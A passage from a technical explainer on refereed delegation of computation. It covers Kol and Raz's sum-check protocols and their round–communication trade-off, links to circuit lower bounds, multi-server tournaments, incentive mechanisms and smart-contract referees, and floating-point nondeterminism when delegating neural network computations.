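3. It multiplies Uᵢ₊₁(0), Uᵢ₊₁(1) and β̃ᵢ(zᵢ, w₀, w₁) to obtain the last term of the sum-check, and checks that Q₂ₘ(δ₂ₘ) equals it. If not, it blames P₀.
4. It checks that T₂ₘ(ζᵢ, γ₂ₘ) = Q₂ₘ(0). If not, it blames P₁.
5. It adds up T₂ₘ(ζᵢ, α) for all α in H and checks that Q₂ₘ₋₁(δ₂ₘ₋₁) equals the total. If not, it blames P₀.
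6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 for the other variables until it has checked Q₀, and sets vᵢ = Q₀.

At the first failed check, the client stops and accepts the other server's output. If every check succeeds, it returns v₀, the value of the output gate.

The client starts checking at the input so that it can compare each new polynomial with a value that must be correct if all the earlier polynomials were. A correct polynomial then always passes, so the client can blame the honest server only after a false polynomial from the other server has passed its check. If the client started at the output, it would compare two claims without knowing whether either was true.

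### The error bound

What remains is to bound the probability that the first false polynomial passes. The partial sums have degree at most 2(h − 1) in each of at most 3m variables, and the curves have degree at most h. Along a curve, the total degree is therefore at most

h · 2(h − 1) · 3m < 6mh².

A false polynomial and the correct one are different polynomials of this degree, so if they have one variable, they agree at fewer than 6mh² numbers in F. The secret number is equally likely to be any element of F except for a few that the protocol rules out, such as those in H. More than half of F remains. The probability that the false polynomial passes is therefore less than

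6mh² / (|F|/2) ≤ 12mh² / 12mh³ = 1/h ≤ 1/log s.

The polynomials Tₗ have two variables and two secret numbers, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma leads to the same bound.

This calculation assumes that the secret number is still random once we know which polynomial is the first false one. This holds because the honest server's replies are all correct, so the identity of the first false polynomial depends only on the questions sent to the dishonest server and that server's own coin tosses. Neither reveals anything about the secret number.

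The bound of 1/log s applies to the whole protocol, not just to each check. The client makes 4m + 2 checks per layer, or 22 per layer for the circuit with a million wires, but the dishonest server needs luck on only one of them, the check of its first false polynomial. If that polynomial passes, the proof assumes the verdict is wrong. A deeper circuit therefore doesn't make an error more likely if s stays the same.

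### Parallel repetition

For a circuit with a million wires, the error bound is 1/20, which is too high for most purposes. Kol and Raz point to parallel repetition, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum use to reduce the error. The client can run several independent copies of the protocol in the same round and accept the majority verdict.

A dishonest server wins any particular group of j copies with probability at most εʲ, where ε is the error of one copy, even though it sees the questions of all copies before it answers any and can use them all in choosing each answer. The honest server answers each copy separately, and the client draws new secret numbers for each. So once the dishonest server has its questions, its chance of winning a copy depends only on its answer in that copy.

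Suppose the client runs 21 copies with ε = 1/20. The dishonest server must win at least 11 of them. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 copies out of 21, so its chance of success is at most 352,716 × (1/20)¹¹, which is less than two in a billion. The messages become 21 times as long, but the protocol still takes one round.

A larger field also reduces the error, because the false polynomials agree with the correct ones at the same number of points out of many more. With about 2⁶⁰ elements instead of 480,000, the bound for the same circuit falls to about one in 50 trillion, and each coefficient takes 60 bits instead of 19. However, a larger field can cause problems in the evaluation of β̃ᵢ.

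### The result for shallow circuits

*Refereed delegation of computation* gives a one-round, statistically sound protocol for log-space uniform NC, the class of shallow circuits with a simple description. Two groups reached the one-round result in 2011. A journal received Kol and Raz's paper on 14 September, and Canetti, Riva and Rothblum released theirs later that month.

In Kol and Raz's version, the client does d · polylog(s) work for a log-space uniform circuit of size s and depth d, plus n · polylog(n) work to evaluate the extension of the length-n input. An honest server does work polynomial in s. In an NC circuit, d and log s are at most polylogarithmic in n, so evaluating the extension dominates and the client's total work is quasi-linear in n, as the definition of refereed delegation requires.

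In the client's checks, only β̃ᵢ, in step 3, requires knowledge of the circuit. Computing it directly could take the client as long as running the whole circuit. Kol and Raz show that when the circuit has a simple description, a machine can compute β̃ᵢ with very little memory. The client can therefore delegate this computation to the same two servers with another one-round game.

To avoid an extra round, the client has to send the questions for this second game before it knows what the servers will disagree about, so it prepares a separate set for every possible disagreement. For each layer, a server may need to consider |F| positions of a point it can't identify, and |F| possible values of β̃ᵢ from each of the two servers, which makes |F|³ sets of questions. This number is polylogarithmic in s, which is enough for the theorem, but for the circuit with a million wires it is about 10¹⁷ per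 layer, and a larger field would increase it. The construction proves that a one-round protocol exists for all these circuits, but no client could use it in this form.

Some circuits are regular enough for the client to compute β̃ᵢ itself in polylogarithmic time. Kol and Raz note that any problem a machine can solve with logarithmic memory has such a circuit, with polylogarithmic depth. But the messages are still long. With Kol and Raz's choice of h, the polynomials Tₗ for one layer of a circuit with a million wires have about 8 million coefficients, so the client would do less work by evaluating the circuit directly.

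Kol and Raz chose these parameters to prove a theorem, not to keep the messages short. Setting h = 2 reduces the degree, and a circuit with a trillion wires would then need about a million coefficients per layer, or 8 megabytes with 64-bit numbers. A client that can perform ten million steps could handle fewer than ten layers. A client that instead searches an execution trace of a trillion steps receives less than 6 kilobytes.

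### Private channels and secret coins

The dispute can be public when the servers send hashes, but in the one-round protocol neither server may see the questions put to the other until it has replied.

In the sum-check example, suppose P₀ is dishonest and sees the curve C₂. It reads off C₂(0) = (2, 0) and solves 9 + 2t = 2 to find the secret number δ₁ = 5. It then sends Q₁(t) = 13t + 6 instead of the correct 12t + 11. Both polynomials equal 3 at t = 5, so the false one passes its check. The client next compares the honest server's T₁(3), which is 11, with Q₁(0), which is now 6. This check fails, and the client blames the honest server. P₀ is certain to win and needs hardly any computing power.

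Kol and Raz therefore give each server a private channel to the client and assume that the servers don't communicate with each other. An honest server must not reveal the client's questions before its opponent has replied. On the internet, the client would normally encrypt the channels to keep them private. But a server with unlimited computing power could break ordinary encryption and read the questions sent to its opponent, so the protocol would again depend on a cryptographic assumption.

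The client also needs new random numbers every time, which the servers can't predict. An ordinary blockchain can't act as the client, because everything it stores is public. The verdict is also less useful as evidence than one from a trace search. If the client publishes its secret numbers afterwards, anyone can repeat the checks, but they can't tell whether the client gave those numbers to one of the servers in advance.

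Because the client asks everything at once, the servers also have to prepare their polynomials even if they agree. In the hash-based protocol, two servers that agree do no extra work. A client could avoid the extra work here by first asking only for the outputs, but then a dispute would take two rounds.

### The need for a shallow circuit

The client needs curves, replies and checks for every layer, so its work is proportional to the depth of the circuit. If each step of a program depends on the one before and there is no known way to run the steps in parallel, a program of T steps becomes a circuit of depth about T. The client would then do more work than if it ran the program itself. With a hash function, the same program requires only log T queries. Extra rounds reduce the factor d in the one-round protocol, but the protocol still works on circuits.

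## How do extra rounds reduce communication?

In one round, the client has to ask detailed questions about every layer of the circuit, because it doesn't yet know where the servers disagree. With more rounds, the client can first search for a short run of layers that contains an error, and ask the detailed questions only about those. Kol and Raz built such a protocol by adding a search before the one-round protocol.

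### The trade-off

Their main theorem covers any circuit of size s and depth d whose gates have at most two inputs. For every whole number r from 1 to log₂ d, there is a protocol with r rounds in which the client and the servers exchange

d^(1/r) · polylog(s)

bits in total. The client accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/log s, as in the one-round protocol, and an honest server's work is polynomial in s.

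When r is about log d / log log s, the factor d^(1/r) falls to log s, so the total communication is polylogarithmic in s. More rounds reduce it little further, because checking even one layer takes polylog(s) bits. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's single-server protocol needs d · polylog(s) rounds and d · polylog(s) bits, so adding a second server reduces both.

### Searching the layers

As before, layer 0 is the output, layer d is the input, and Ṽᵢ is the low-degree extension of layer i. The client divides the layers into k = 2⌈d^(1/r)⌉ parts, where the brackets mean rounding up. It spends r − 1 rounds on the search, and each round works as follows:

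1. The client picks layers that divide the remaining range into k nearly equal parts.
2. For each of these layers, it sends P₁ a random curve Zᵢ, and sends P₀ only the point zᵢ that the curve reaches at a secret number ζᵢ.
3. P₁ returns a polynomial Uᵢ for the values of Ṽᵢ along the whole curve. P₀ returns a single value uᵢ for the point.
4. The client compares Uᵢ(ζᵢ) with uᵢ. It continues with a part where the servers agree at the end nearer the input and disagree at the end nearer the output.

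The first round includes the input and output layers. If the servers agree about the output, the client accepts it. If they disagree about the input, the client itself computes the value of the input's extension and rejects the server that got it wrong. Otherwise they agree about the input and disagree about the output, so there must be at least one part of the circuit where they agree at the end nearer the input and disagree at the end nearer the output.

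Each round shortens the range by a factor of at least k/2, even if the parts are slightly uneven. After r − 1 rounds, the number of layers left is at most

(d + 1) / (k/2)^(r−1) ≤ 2d / d^((r−1)/r) = 2d^(1/r) ≤ k.

In the last round, the client runs the one-round protocol on these layers as if they were a complete circuit. It starts from the value the servers agreed on instead of computing the input's extension. If no check fails, it gets a value for the disputed layer and compares it with the one P₀ reported earlier. If they match, P₀ wins; otherwise, P₁ wins.

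### A circuit with a million layers

Suppose the circuit has a trillion wires and a depth of d = 1,000,000. With h = 2 and 64-bit numbers, the one-round protocol needs about 8 megabytes per layer, as estimated in the previous section. In the search, the client sends 160 numbers and receives 82 for each layer, which is only about 2 kilobytes.

| Rounds (r) | Parts per search round (k) | Layers queried in the search | Layers left for the last round | Total data |
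|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no search | 0 | 1,000,000 | 8 TB |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 4 GB |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | 25 | 200 MB |
| 4 | 64 | 192 | 4 | 32 MB |

For this circuit, log d / log log s is about 4. A client limited to ten million steps could process the four million numbers it receives in the four-round version, but not the 25 million in the three-round version.

The table follows Kol and Raz's choice of k, which keeps the number of layers in each round about equal. This is enough for the theorem, since the polylogarithmic factor hides the difference between 2 kilobytes and 8 megabytes. In practice, the client can reduce communication by searching more finely. If it splits the range into 1,000 parts in each of two search rounds, only one layer remains for the third round. The two search rounds together then take about 4 megabytes and the last round 8, so all three need 12 megabytes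 instead of 200.

### Compared with a search over time

The search over layers follows the same plan as bisection over an execution trace:

| | Search over time | Search over layers |
|---|---|---|
| What the client searches | T steps of a program | d layers of a circuit |
| Where the servers must agree | The starting configuration | The input layer |
| What stands for the full data | A digest of the configuration | The value of the layer's extension at one random point |
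| How a false report could match | The server finds a collision | Two polynomials happen to meet at the secret point |
| What the client does at the end | Runs one step | Runs the one-round protocol on a few layers |

A digest commits a server to a whole configuration, whereas many different layers can give the same value of a polynomial. Even so, the one-round protocol needs only one such value to start. If the servers agree on the value, it must be correct, because one of them is honest.

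However, the client also uses the values of P₁'s polynomial at 0 and 1 to move to the next layer. A dishonest P₁ could send a false polynomial that is correct at ζᵢ, so ζᵢ must be random and hidden from P₁, as in the one-round protocol.

The client's choice of part also matters, because when it asks about 2,000 layers at once, a dishonest P₁ can send 2,000 false polynomials, and one of them may pass by luck. Kol and Raz don't specify which part to choose if several qualify, but the one nearest the input is a safe choice. Then only the first false polynomial, counting from the input, has to fail its comparison, because the client stops there and ignores any accidental matches further on.

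The two searches end differently because a step of a program changes only a few memory cells, while a circuit computes every gate in a layer from scratch. A layer may have millions of gates, and the value of its extension at a random point depends on all of them. So even after the search isolates a single layer, the client can't recompute it and needs the servers' help with the sum.

### A client that doesn't read the circuit

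The client would gain nothing from the short messages if it had to read a description of all trillion wires. As in the one-round protocol, it needs that description only for the wiring values β̃ᵢ(zᵢ, w₀, w₁), and it can do all the other checks in polylog(s) time.

When the circuit is log-space uniform, a machine can compute β̃ᵢ with only O(log s) bits of memory, though it may take time polynomial in s. The three points that β̃ᵢ takes as input are also only O(log s) bits long, so relative to the input length, the computation needs little memory but perhaps exponential time. Feige and Kilian's one-round game handles exactly such problems, with messages polynomial in the input length, which here means polylog(s) bits.

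The simplest version of the protocol takes r + 2 rounds:

1. The client runs the first r rounds as before but postpones its verdict.
2. It sends both servers the points zᵢ, w₀ and w₁ for each of the remaining layers, and asks for the value of β̃ᵢ. The points no longer have to be secret, because the servers have already sent their polynomials. If the servers agree on all the values, the values are correct.
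3. If they disagree on any value, the client picks one and settles it with a smaller refereed game in the last round. The loser has reported a false value, so the client accepts the other server's output for the whole circuit.

Kol and Raz use their own one-round protocol for the smaller game because an honest server in Feige and Kilian's original game might need more than polynomial time in s. They apply the protocol to a shallow circuit for β̃ᵢ whose connections are regular enough for the client to work out alone, so there can't be another dispute about its wiring.

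They then fit the two extra rounds into round r. The client can't send the points earlier because they would reveal its secret numbers. But P₁ already has w₀, w₁ and a curve through zᵢ, so it can report β̃ᵢ along that curve. P₀ has zᵢ and a line through the point formed by w₀ and w₁, so it can report β̃ᵢ along that line. The client compares the two polynomials at the one place where they describe the same value. It also has to include questions for every smaller game that might become necessary, which makes the one-round version impractical. With two extra rounds, the client needs questions for at most one such game, so implementers would probably prefer that version.

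The client also saves time by preparing questions only for the layers it asks about. One layer's questions don't depend on another's, so in the three-round example the client prepares questions for roughly 425 layers instead of a million. Its total running time is d^(1/r) · polylog(s), plus n · polylog(n) to evaluate the extension of an input of length n. The error bound rises to 2/log s.

Kol and Raz note that log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size decide exactly the problems in P. A client can therefore delegate any polynomial-time computation in quasi-linear time, using about log n / log log n rounds. This requires no hash function and works even if the computation can't run in parallel. Like the one-round protocol, this version requires private channels and secret random numbers.

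It also makes far more work for the servers than searching a trace. The obvious way to turn a program into a circuit is to give each step at least one layer and each bit of memory a gate in that layer. For a program with a trillion steps and a million bits of memory, the circuit has at least 10¹⁸ gates, a million times the number of steps. The servers have to evaluate every gate and then compute the polynomials.

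### The connection with circuit lower bounds

The trade-off also bears on the old problem in complexity theory of proving that a function has no small or shallow circuit. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson connected this problem to the number of bits two people must exchange.

In this setting, Alice holds an n-bit string x, Bob holds an n-bit string y, and they want to find f(x, y) with the help of two competing provers who know both strings. Everyone communicates over private channels, and a protocol is measured only by the number of bits the four participants exchange.

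Alice can play the client in Kol and Raz's protocol even though she has only half the input. The client uses the input only to evaluate its extension at one point, and this value is a weighted sum of the input bits. Bob can therefore compute his part of the sum and send it to Alice as a single number, however long their strings are. Suppose Alice holds the bits 1 and 0, Bob holds 1 and 1, and the four bits are the values of a polynomial at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At t = 5, modulo 17, the four weights are 13, 15, 14 and 10. Alice's bits contribute 13. Bob's contribute 14 + 10 = 24, or 7 modulo 17. He sends Alice the 7, and she adds it to 13 to get 20, or 3 modulo 17.

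If f has a circuit of size s and depth d, Alice and Bob can therefore compute f in r rounds with d^(1/r) · polylog(s) bits of communication. The circuit doesn't need a simple description, because Alice and Bob have unlimited time to study it. For a function in NC, s is polynomial in n and d is polylogarithmic, so one round with polylog(n) bits is enough. So if every one-round protocol for f needs more than polylog(n) bits, f is not in NC.

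A similar argument applies to Aaronson and Wigderson's protocols for P, which use polylogarithmic rounds and communication. A proof that no such protocol can decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable would imply that P ≠ NP. They also give a version with a single prover. Proving a lower bound for that version should be easier, because one prover helps Alice and Bob less, but it would only separate NP from NL, a class contained in P.

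Karchmer and Wigderson's earlier method also derived circuit lower bounds from communication lower bounds, but it needs them for relations, where a question may have several valid answers. The newer method needs them only for functions. Kol and Raz find the one-round case especially appealing because it reduces a statement about circuits to a fairly simple combinatorial one.

Nobody has yet proved such a lower bound, and the usual candidates for hard functions are too easy in this setting to give one. One candidate is the inner product, the number of positions where both strings have a 1. Aaronson and Wigderson found a protocol for it that uses a single prover and only about √n · log n bits, although they remark that many consider it the hardest function in communication complexity. The prover sends one polynomial, which Alice and Bob test at a random point. Two messages from the prover reduce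 the communication to about n^(1/3) · log n bits, and three reduce it to about n^(1/4) · log n, so extra rounds help in much the same way as in Kol and Raz's theorem. With two competing provers, Kol and Raz's protocol finds any bit of the inner product in one round with polylog(n) bits, because the inner product has circuits of logarithmic depth.

### Later work

Whether the factor d^(1/r) is necessary is an open question and may stay open for a long time. Proving that a problem in P needs more than polylogarithmic communication in one round would also settle a major open problem, by showing that P is not contained in NC.

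There is little sign that anyone has improved the trade-off. ECCC's *Reports tagged with Refereed Games*, a keyword page in an archive of complexity theory papers, lists only Kol and Raz's report, but this is weak evidence because related papers may use other keywords. Canetti and colleagues cite Kol and Raz as one of the sources of the model that they extend from computation to learning. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) uses Aaronson and Wigderson's link between communication and circuits in the opposite direction, to show that a broad family of existing techniques can't prove certain circuit lower bounds.

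## What if there are many servers, or none is honest by nature?

A client that doubts both of its servers can hire more, since only one needs to be honest. Suppose each server in a large pool is dishonest with probability 1/5, independently of the others. If the client picks five at random, the probability that all five are dishonest is (1/5)⁵, or one in 3,125. The probability that a majority are dishonest is about 6%, so a vote among the same servers would fail far more often than refereed delegation.

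Large volunteer projects have usually relied on matching answers instead. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search astronomical data for signs of extraterrestrial life, gave each task to two volunteers. If their results differed, it contacted more volunteers until enough results agreed (Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann, *Supervised Distributed Computing*, 2025). A client that can settle disputes doesn't need a certain number of matching results, but it needs a way to run disputes among more than two servers.

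### Disputes between every pair

The simplest method is to run the two-server protocol between every pair of servers that disagree. If all N answers differ, this takes N(N − 1)/2 disputes, or 45 for ten servers. An honest server wins all its disputes, and every server with a wrong answer loses its dispute against an honest server. The client can therefore accept the answer of any server that has lost no dispute. If there are several such servers, they all have the same answer.

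The disputes can run at the same time, so the client waits no longer than it would with two servers. With the one-round protocol based on polynomials, all the disputes fit into one round. The dishonest servers get up to N − 1 chances to beat the honest one by luck, so an error probability of ε per dispute becomes at most (N − 1)ε overall. If the error probability per dispute is below two in a billion, the total for 300 opponents is below one in a million.

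The drawback is that the honest server may have to defend its answer in N − 1 disputes at once, each of which can require it to rerun parts of the program. A dishonest company that registers under hundreds of names could overwhelm the honest server.

### Eliminating one server at a time

The client can instead dismiss the loser of each dispute before starting the next, as in a refereed game with several provers. With N servers, this takes at most N − 1 disputes, so ten servers need at most nine instead of 45.

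Nehab and Teixeira describe a version in which all the remaining servers take part in the same binary search, and the client treats a difference between any two reports as a disagreement. The client then runs the disputed step itself and dismisses every server whose reported result differs from its own. One search may remove many servers, but dishonest servers can prevent this by taking turns so that only one departs from the true trace in each search. The client therefore still needs up to N − 1 searches.

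Servers that return the same answer have nothing to dispute, so the client could group them into a team and let one member represent it. But if that member loses, the client must dismiss only that member, not the whole team. Suppose an honest server and a dishonest one both return the correct answer, 15, and a third server, an ally of the dishonest one, returns 7. If the dishonest member represents the team, it can misreport a configuration and lose on purpose. A client that dismissed the whole team would then accept 7.

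### A tournament between traces

Nehab and Teixeira solve this problem by having each server submit a Merkle root for its whole execution trace at the start. The client puts servers on the same team only if they submit the same root, and during the search it checks each report against that root. A false report fails this check, so no member can lose on purpose, and any other member can reply instead. The client can therefore dismiss the whole losing team and run the disputes as a knockout tournament, which halves the number of teams in each round.

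For 301 servers that all submit different answers, the three methods compare as follows:

| | Every pair | Elimination | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes in total | 45,150 | Up to 300 | 300 |
| Disputes the honest server handles at once | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Disputes one after another | 1 | Up to 300 | 9 |

A client that receives 6 kilobytes per dispute receives about 270 megabytes if every pair of servers plays, and less than 2 megabytes with elimination. Nehab and Teixeira ran a tournament of this size with their electricity-billing program. It took 128 minutes with all the participants on one machine, and they estimate that it would take 72 minutes if each had its own processor core. Their figures suggest that a dispute without commitments to the trace takes about two minutes, so elimination would take almost ten hours. The tournament's disadvantage is that it requires extra hashing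 on every run.

The delay matters most when the client is a blockchain that anyone can join under any number of names. Optimistic rollups, which move transactions off a blockchain and let observers challenge the results, use refereed disputes in this setting. If each dispute takes two weeks, an attacker with 256 false claims could prolong elimination for almost ten years, but a tournament for only about 16 weeks.

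Nehab and colleagues shorten this in *Dave* by giving claims less time per round but letting them fail more than once. In one setting, the client puts the claims into groups of eight, and each claim plays the other seven at once. A claim is eliminated after failing to win its group a fixed number of times. That number is high enough that an attacker who can block honest messages for a total of one week can't eliminate an honest claim. With 256 false claims, they calculate a maximum of 21 days if the attacker blocks no messages and 36 days if it uses the whole week. With four billion false claims, the maximums are 29 and 47 days. All four figures assume the most effective delaying strategy the team found by computer search. The bound proven in *Dave* also grows only logarithmically with the number of false claims, but has larger constants.

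### When no server is honest

More servers don't help if none of them is honest. They can agree on a wrong answer in advance, and a client that pays them for matching answers encourages this.

A server that sees another server's answer before the deadline can copy it instead of running the program. If the copied answer is correct, the client still gets the right result, but it has paid for two executions and received one. If the answer is wrong, neither server disputes it, so the client accepts it.

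The servers might also share a fault. A mistake in the client's program doesn't count, because the client asked for that program's output. But a defective compiler or processor can make two servers depart from the program at the same step and return the same wrong answer. Neither server is then honest as refereed delegation defines it, because neither ran the program correctly. Payments can't help, because neither operator knows the answer is wrong. A client can reduce the risk by requiring the servers to use different compilers and hardware. A fault in only one server then leads to a dispute, which the client settles by running the disputed step itself.

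Collusion and copying are different because the servers choose them. Even if no server is honest by nature, the client may be able to make honesty the most profitable choice.

### The Minimal Refereed Mechanism

Kong and colleagues replace the honest server with two servers that care only about money. Their mechanism resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two partners in crime gains by betraying the other. It works as follows:

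1. The client sends both servers the program and a hash key.
2. Each server privately submits a report that contains the answer, the number of steps and the Merkle root of the whole execution trace.
3. If the reports match, the client pays each server d₁, which covers the work of running the program and building the tree, plus a surplus b.
4. If they differ, the client runs a dispute. It pays each winner d₂, which is about twice as much, and each loser nothing.

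The client needs time and memory proportional to log S + log T to run a dispute. If both servers act in their own interest, the client only compares their reports and never has to run a dispute. It must still be able to run one, because that threat keeps the servers honest.

For a small example, suppose that running the program and building the tree costs a server 100, defending the result in a dispute costs 1, and the surplus is 10. Kong and colleagues' formulas give

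d₁ = 100 + 10 = 110 and d₂ = 2 × (100 + 1) + 2 × 10 = 222.

The table shows the first server's profit, which is its payment minus the cost of its work. The table omits the tiny chance of guessing a Merkle root.

| First server's choice | Second server runs the program | Second server submits an agreed false report |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | 110 − 100 = 10 | 222 − 101 = 121 |
| Guess a report | 0 | 0 or 222 |
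| Submit the agreed false report | 0 | 110 |
| Copy the second server's report | 110 | 110 |

Guessing against an honest server earns nothing, so running the program is better, but only because the reports include the Merkle root. If they contained only a yes-or-no answer, a guess would match half the time and earn 55 on average, more than the honest profit of 10. The client would have to offer a surplus of over 100 to make honest work more profitable than guessing. With the root in the report, a surplus as small as 0.2 is enough under the formulas.

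Colluding servers earn 110 each without doing any work. But if one keeps the agreement, the other can earn 121 by running the program and exposing its partner, which then gets nothing. Both have this incentive, so neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

The exception is copying, because a server that copies an honest report earns 110 instead of 10. The mechanism therefore works only if the servers can't see each other's reports before submitting their own.

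### What the equilibrium proves

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither server can gain by changing its strategy if the other doesn't change its own. Kong and colleagues prove that their mechanism has an equilibrium in which both servers report truthfully, and that both submit the correct report in every equilibrium.

The hardest case to exclude is one where a server wins a dispute with a lie. The client can expose any lie that meets an honest opponent, but its verdict may be arbitrary when both servers lie. Suppose the first server wins this way with probability p and the second with probability q. If the first server ran the program instead, it would give up at most 101 whenever its lie would have won, but it would gain at least 121 whenever the second server's lie would have won. It has no reason to switch only if

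101p ≥ 121q.

The same argument for the second server gives 101q ≥ 121p. Both inequalities can hold only if p and q are zero. Kong and colleagues then show that the other kinds of cheating also have probability zero in equilibrium.

However, telling the truth is not always the best reply. Suppose the second server stops partway through the program and reports an intermediate value as the answer. The first server can run the program for one more step, report a different false answer and win 222 with little computation. This isn't an equilibrium, because the second server would then do better by running the whole program. But the client has to assume that each server correctly anticipates what the other will do. A server that doesn't want to guess can be honest, since honest work earns a profit even against an irrational opponent.

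Kong and colleagues also remark that a collision-resistant hash function, which is enough when one server is honest, "seems not to be enough" in their setting. With one honest server, the client only has to stop a cheating server from presenting false data under a true digest. Here it also has to stop a lazy server from submitting the true digest without doing the work. A collision-resistant function could still allow a shortcut to the Merkle root. They therefore treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose value on any input is unpredictable to anyone who hasn't evaluated it on that input. No real function fully meets this description, so their proof needs a stronger assumption than the original protocol does.

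### Promises and bribes

Kong and colleagues let the servers talk freely but assume that they can't make binding promises about money. In the example, betrayal earns a server only 11 more than collusion. If its partner can guarantee it 12 for keeping the agreement, the incentive to betray disappears, and the partner still keeps 98 of its 110. Two servers with the same owner don't need a promise, because together they earn 220 by submitting a false report and only 20 by working honestly.

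Many designs add a deposit that a server forfeits if it loses a dispute. With a deposit of 50, a server that guesses against an honest server would lose 50 instead of earning 0. Nehab and Teixeira describe a scheme in which the winner gets half of the loser's deposit and the other half is destroyed. They object that the deposit has to grow with the value of the result. A fixed deposit is too small to deter fraud when enough money is at stake, and a large one excludes servers that can't afford it.

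*Calyx* (2025), which proposes a payment system for blockchains, points out that a verifier who cares only about money won't report fraud if a bribe is larger than the reward for reporting it. A cheat has to bribe everyone who might report the fraud. So as the amount at stake grows, *Calyx* proposes increasing either the cheat's deposit, which funds the reward, or the number of verifiers.

### A smart contract as referee

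In the protocols so far, the servers trust the client to announce the true verdict and to pay. A smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers store and run, can take over both tasks. The client deposits the payment in advance, and the contract compares the answers, settles disputes and releases the money.

*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* (Avizheh, Nabi and Safavi-Naini, 2024) presents protocols of this kind for two servers and for any number of servers, based on those of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, along with a prototype for the Ethereum blockchain. Its security proofs use the universal composability framework, which compares a protocol with an ideal version in which a fully trustworthy party does the referee's job. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do nothing to it that would be impossible in the ideal version, even when other protocols run at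 the same time. This suits a blockchain, where many contracts run side by side and the same people may use several.

However, Avizheh's thesis, *Secure Smart Contract-based Computation (Verifiable computation, Fair two-party protocols, and Resource sharing)* (2024), shows that simply replacing a trusted referee with a contract can open a protocol to new attacks. Everyone can read the inputs and messages, which is a problem for a client with confidential data and also makes it easy for one server to copy another's answer. Küpçü and Safavi-Naini (2021), in *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation*, found that earlier payment schemes fail in this setting, although their designers had proved them correct.

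*Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts* (Nabi, 2020) analyzes the copy attack for two servers, one malicious and the other interested only in money. Whether the malicious server posts a correct answer or a false one, the second server receives its reward if it either runs the program or copies the posted answer, and copying takes less work. If it copies a false answer, the contract receives two matching reports and accepts that answer.

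The protocol Nabi presents tests the servers even when they agree. Each server submits its answer, the length of its trace and the Merkle root of all its configurations. If the reports match, the contract asks each server for a different configuration and its Merkle path. With eight configurations, it might ask one server for the first and the other for the third. The first server's path contains a single digest covering configurations 3 and 4, but the second server needs configuration 3 itself and the separate digest of configuration 4. If the second server has only copied the first, it can't extract these from what it has seen, so it would have to run at least part of the program.

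The servers can also submit sealed reports:

1. Each server posts a hash of its name, its report and a long random number.
2. Once both hashes are on the blockchain, each server reveals its report and its random number.
3. The contract checks the hashes and compares the reports.

During the first step, a copier sees only a hash and can't recover the report from it. The hash has to include the server's name. Otherwise, a copier could post the same hash and later repeat the other server's report and number.

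Biçer and Küpçü (2026), in *Delegate*, use commitments in this way and contrast them with earlier solutions that only make copying unprofitable. They also claim a proof of security against coalitions in a protocol for more than two servers. Such a proof must rely on something outside the coalition. If all the servers act as a single party and the client only compares their reports, they earn as much for a shared false report as for the true one, and do less work, whatever the payments are.

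### Paying servers to check

It would be cheaper to pay one server for the result and let others challenge it. But if the first server never cheats, a challenger that checks every result spends money on the work and earns nothing. The challengers may then stop checking, which makes cheating safe. This is called the verifier's dilemma. Kong and colleagues argue that TrueBit, the blockchain system with time limits described earlier, has a form of this problem, because in equilibrium servers should occasionally skip the work and report at random.

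*Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests in which a challenger has to prove that it has been checking, and pays a penalty if its reply is wrong or late. This gives the challenger a reason to check even if nobody ever cheats. In the paper's game-theoretic analysis, modest penalties and infrequent tests can be enough.

The reward for a successful challenge raises a further difficulty, because the cheat can have an accomplice challenge it and collect the money. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, analyse when honest challengers can still cover their costs. Suppose there are 100 challengers, and each spends 10 on checking the result and 5 on carrying out a challenge. If only the first successful challenger gets the reward, the outcome depends on who decides the order:

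- If the cheat decides, its accomplice always comes first. An honest challenger loses the 10 it spent on checking.
- If a third party sells the first place to the highest bidder, competition drives up the price until the winner's remaining profit no longer covers the cost of checking.
- If the order is random, each challenger wins once in 100 times, so the reward must be at least 100 × 10 + 5 = 1,005.

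If all successful challengers share the reward, the order no longer matters. The reward must then be at least 100 × 15 = 1,500, because every challenger also pays for carrying out its challenge. Suppose the cheat deposited 2,000. The challengers share 1,500 of it, and the contract destroys the other 500. If 40 of the 100 challengers are accomplices, they recover 600, and the cheat's side still loses 1,400.

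Lee and colleagues conclude that sharing the reward avoids the scaling problem of paying a single winner. But by their formulas, the shared reward also grows in proportion to the number of challengers, and in this example it is larger than the reward for a random order. The clearer advantage of sharing is that it protects honest challengers even when the cheat controls the order.

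## Does the method work for neural networks?

A client can delegate training or running a neural network like any other computation, provided that two honest servers get the same result. They often don't, because neural networks mostly multiply and add floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. A computer rounds the result of every operation to fit, so the order of the operations can change the answer.

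### Why honest servers disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216, but between that number and its double only for the even ones. A computer can therefore get two results for 16,777,216 + 1 + 1:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216. The first addition should give 16,777,217, which the computer can't store. The usual rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216, and the same happens in the second addition.
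- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218. The two ones make 2, and the computer can store the total exactly.

Both results comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most machine learning computations, split long sums among many threads. Different GPUs split them differently, so they add the numbers in different orders. The order can also change on a single GPU, depending on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through a language model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, although the model always picked the most likely next word.

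One differing bit changes the whole digest, so the client can't tell a rounding difference from a different model. The search then ends at the first sum that the two GPUs grouped differently. The client computes this sum on its own hardware and rejects a server that grouped it differently from the client, even if that server is honest. A dishonest server can use such a step to hide a falsification later in the run.

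The client can either make all honest servers round in the same way or accept small differences between them.

### Finding the disputed operation with Verde

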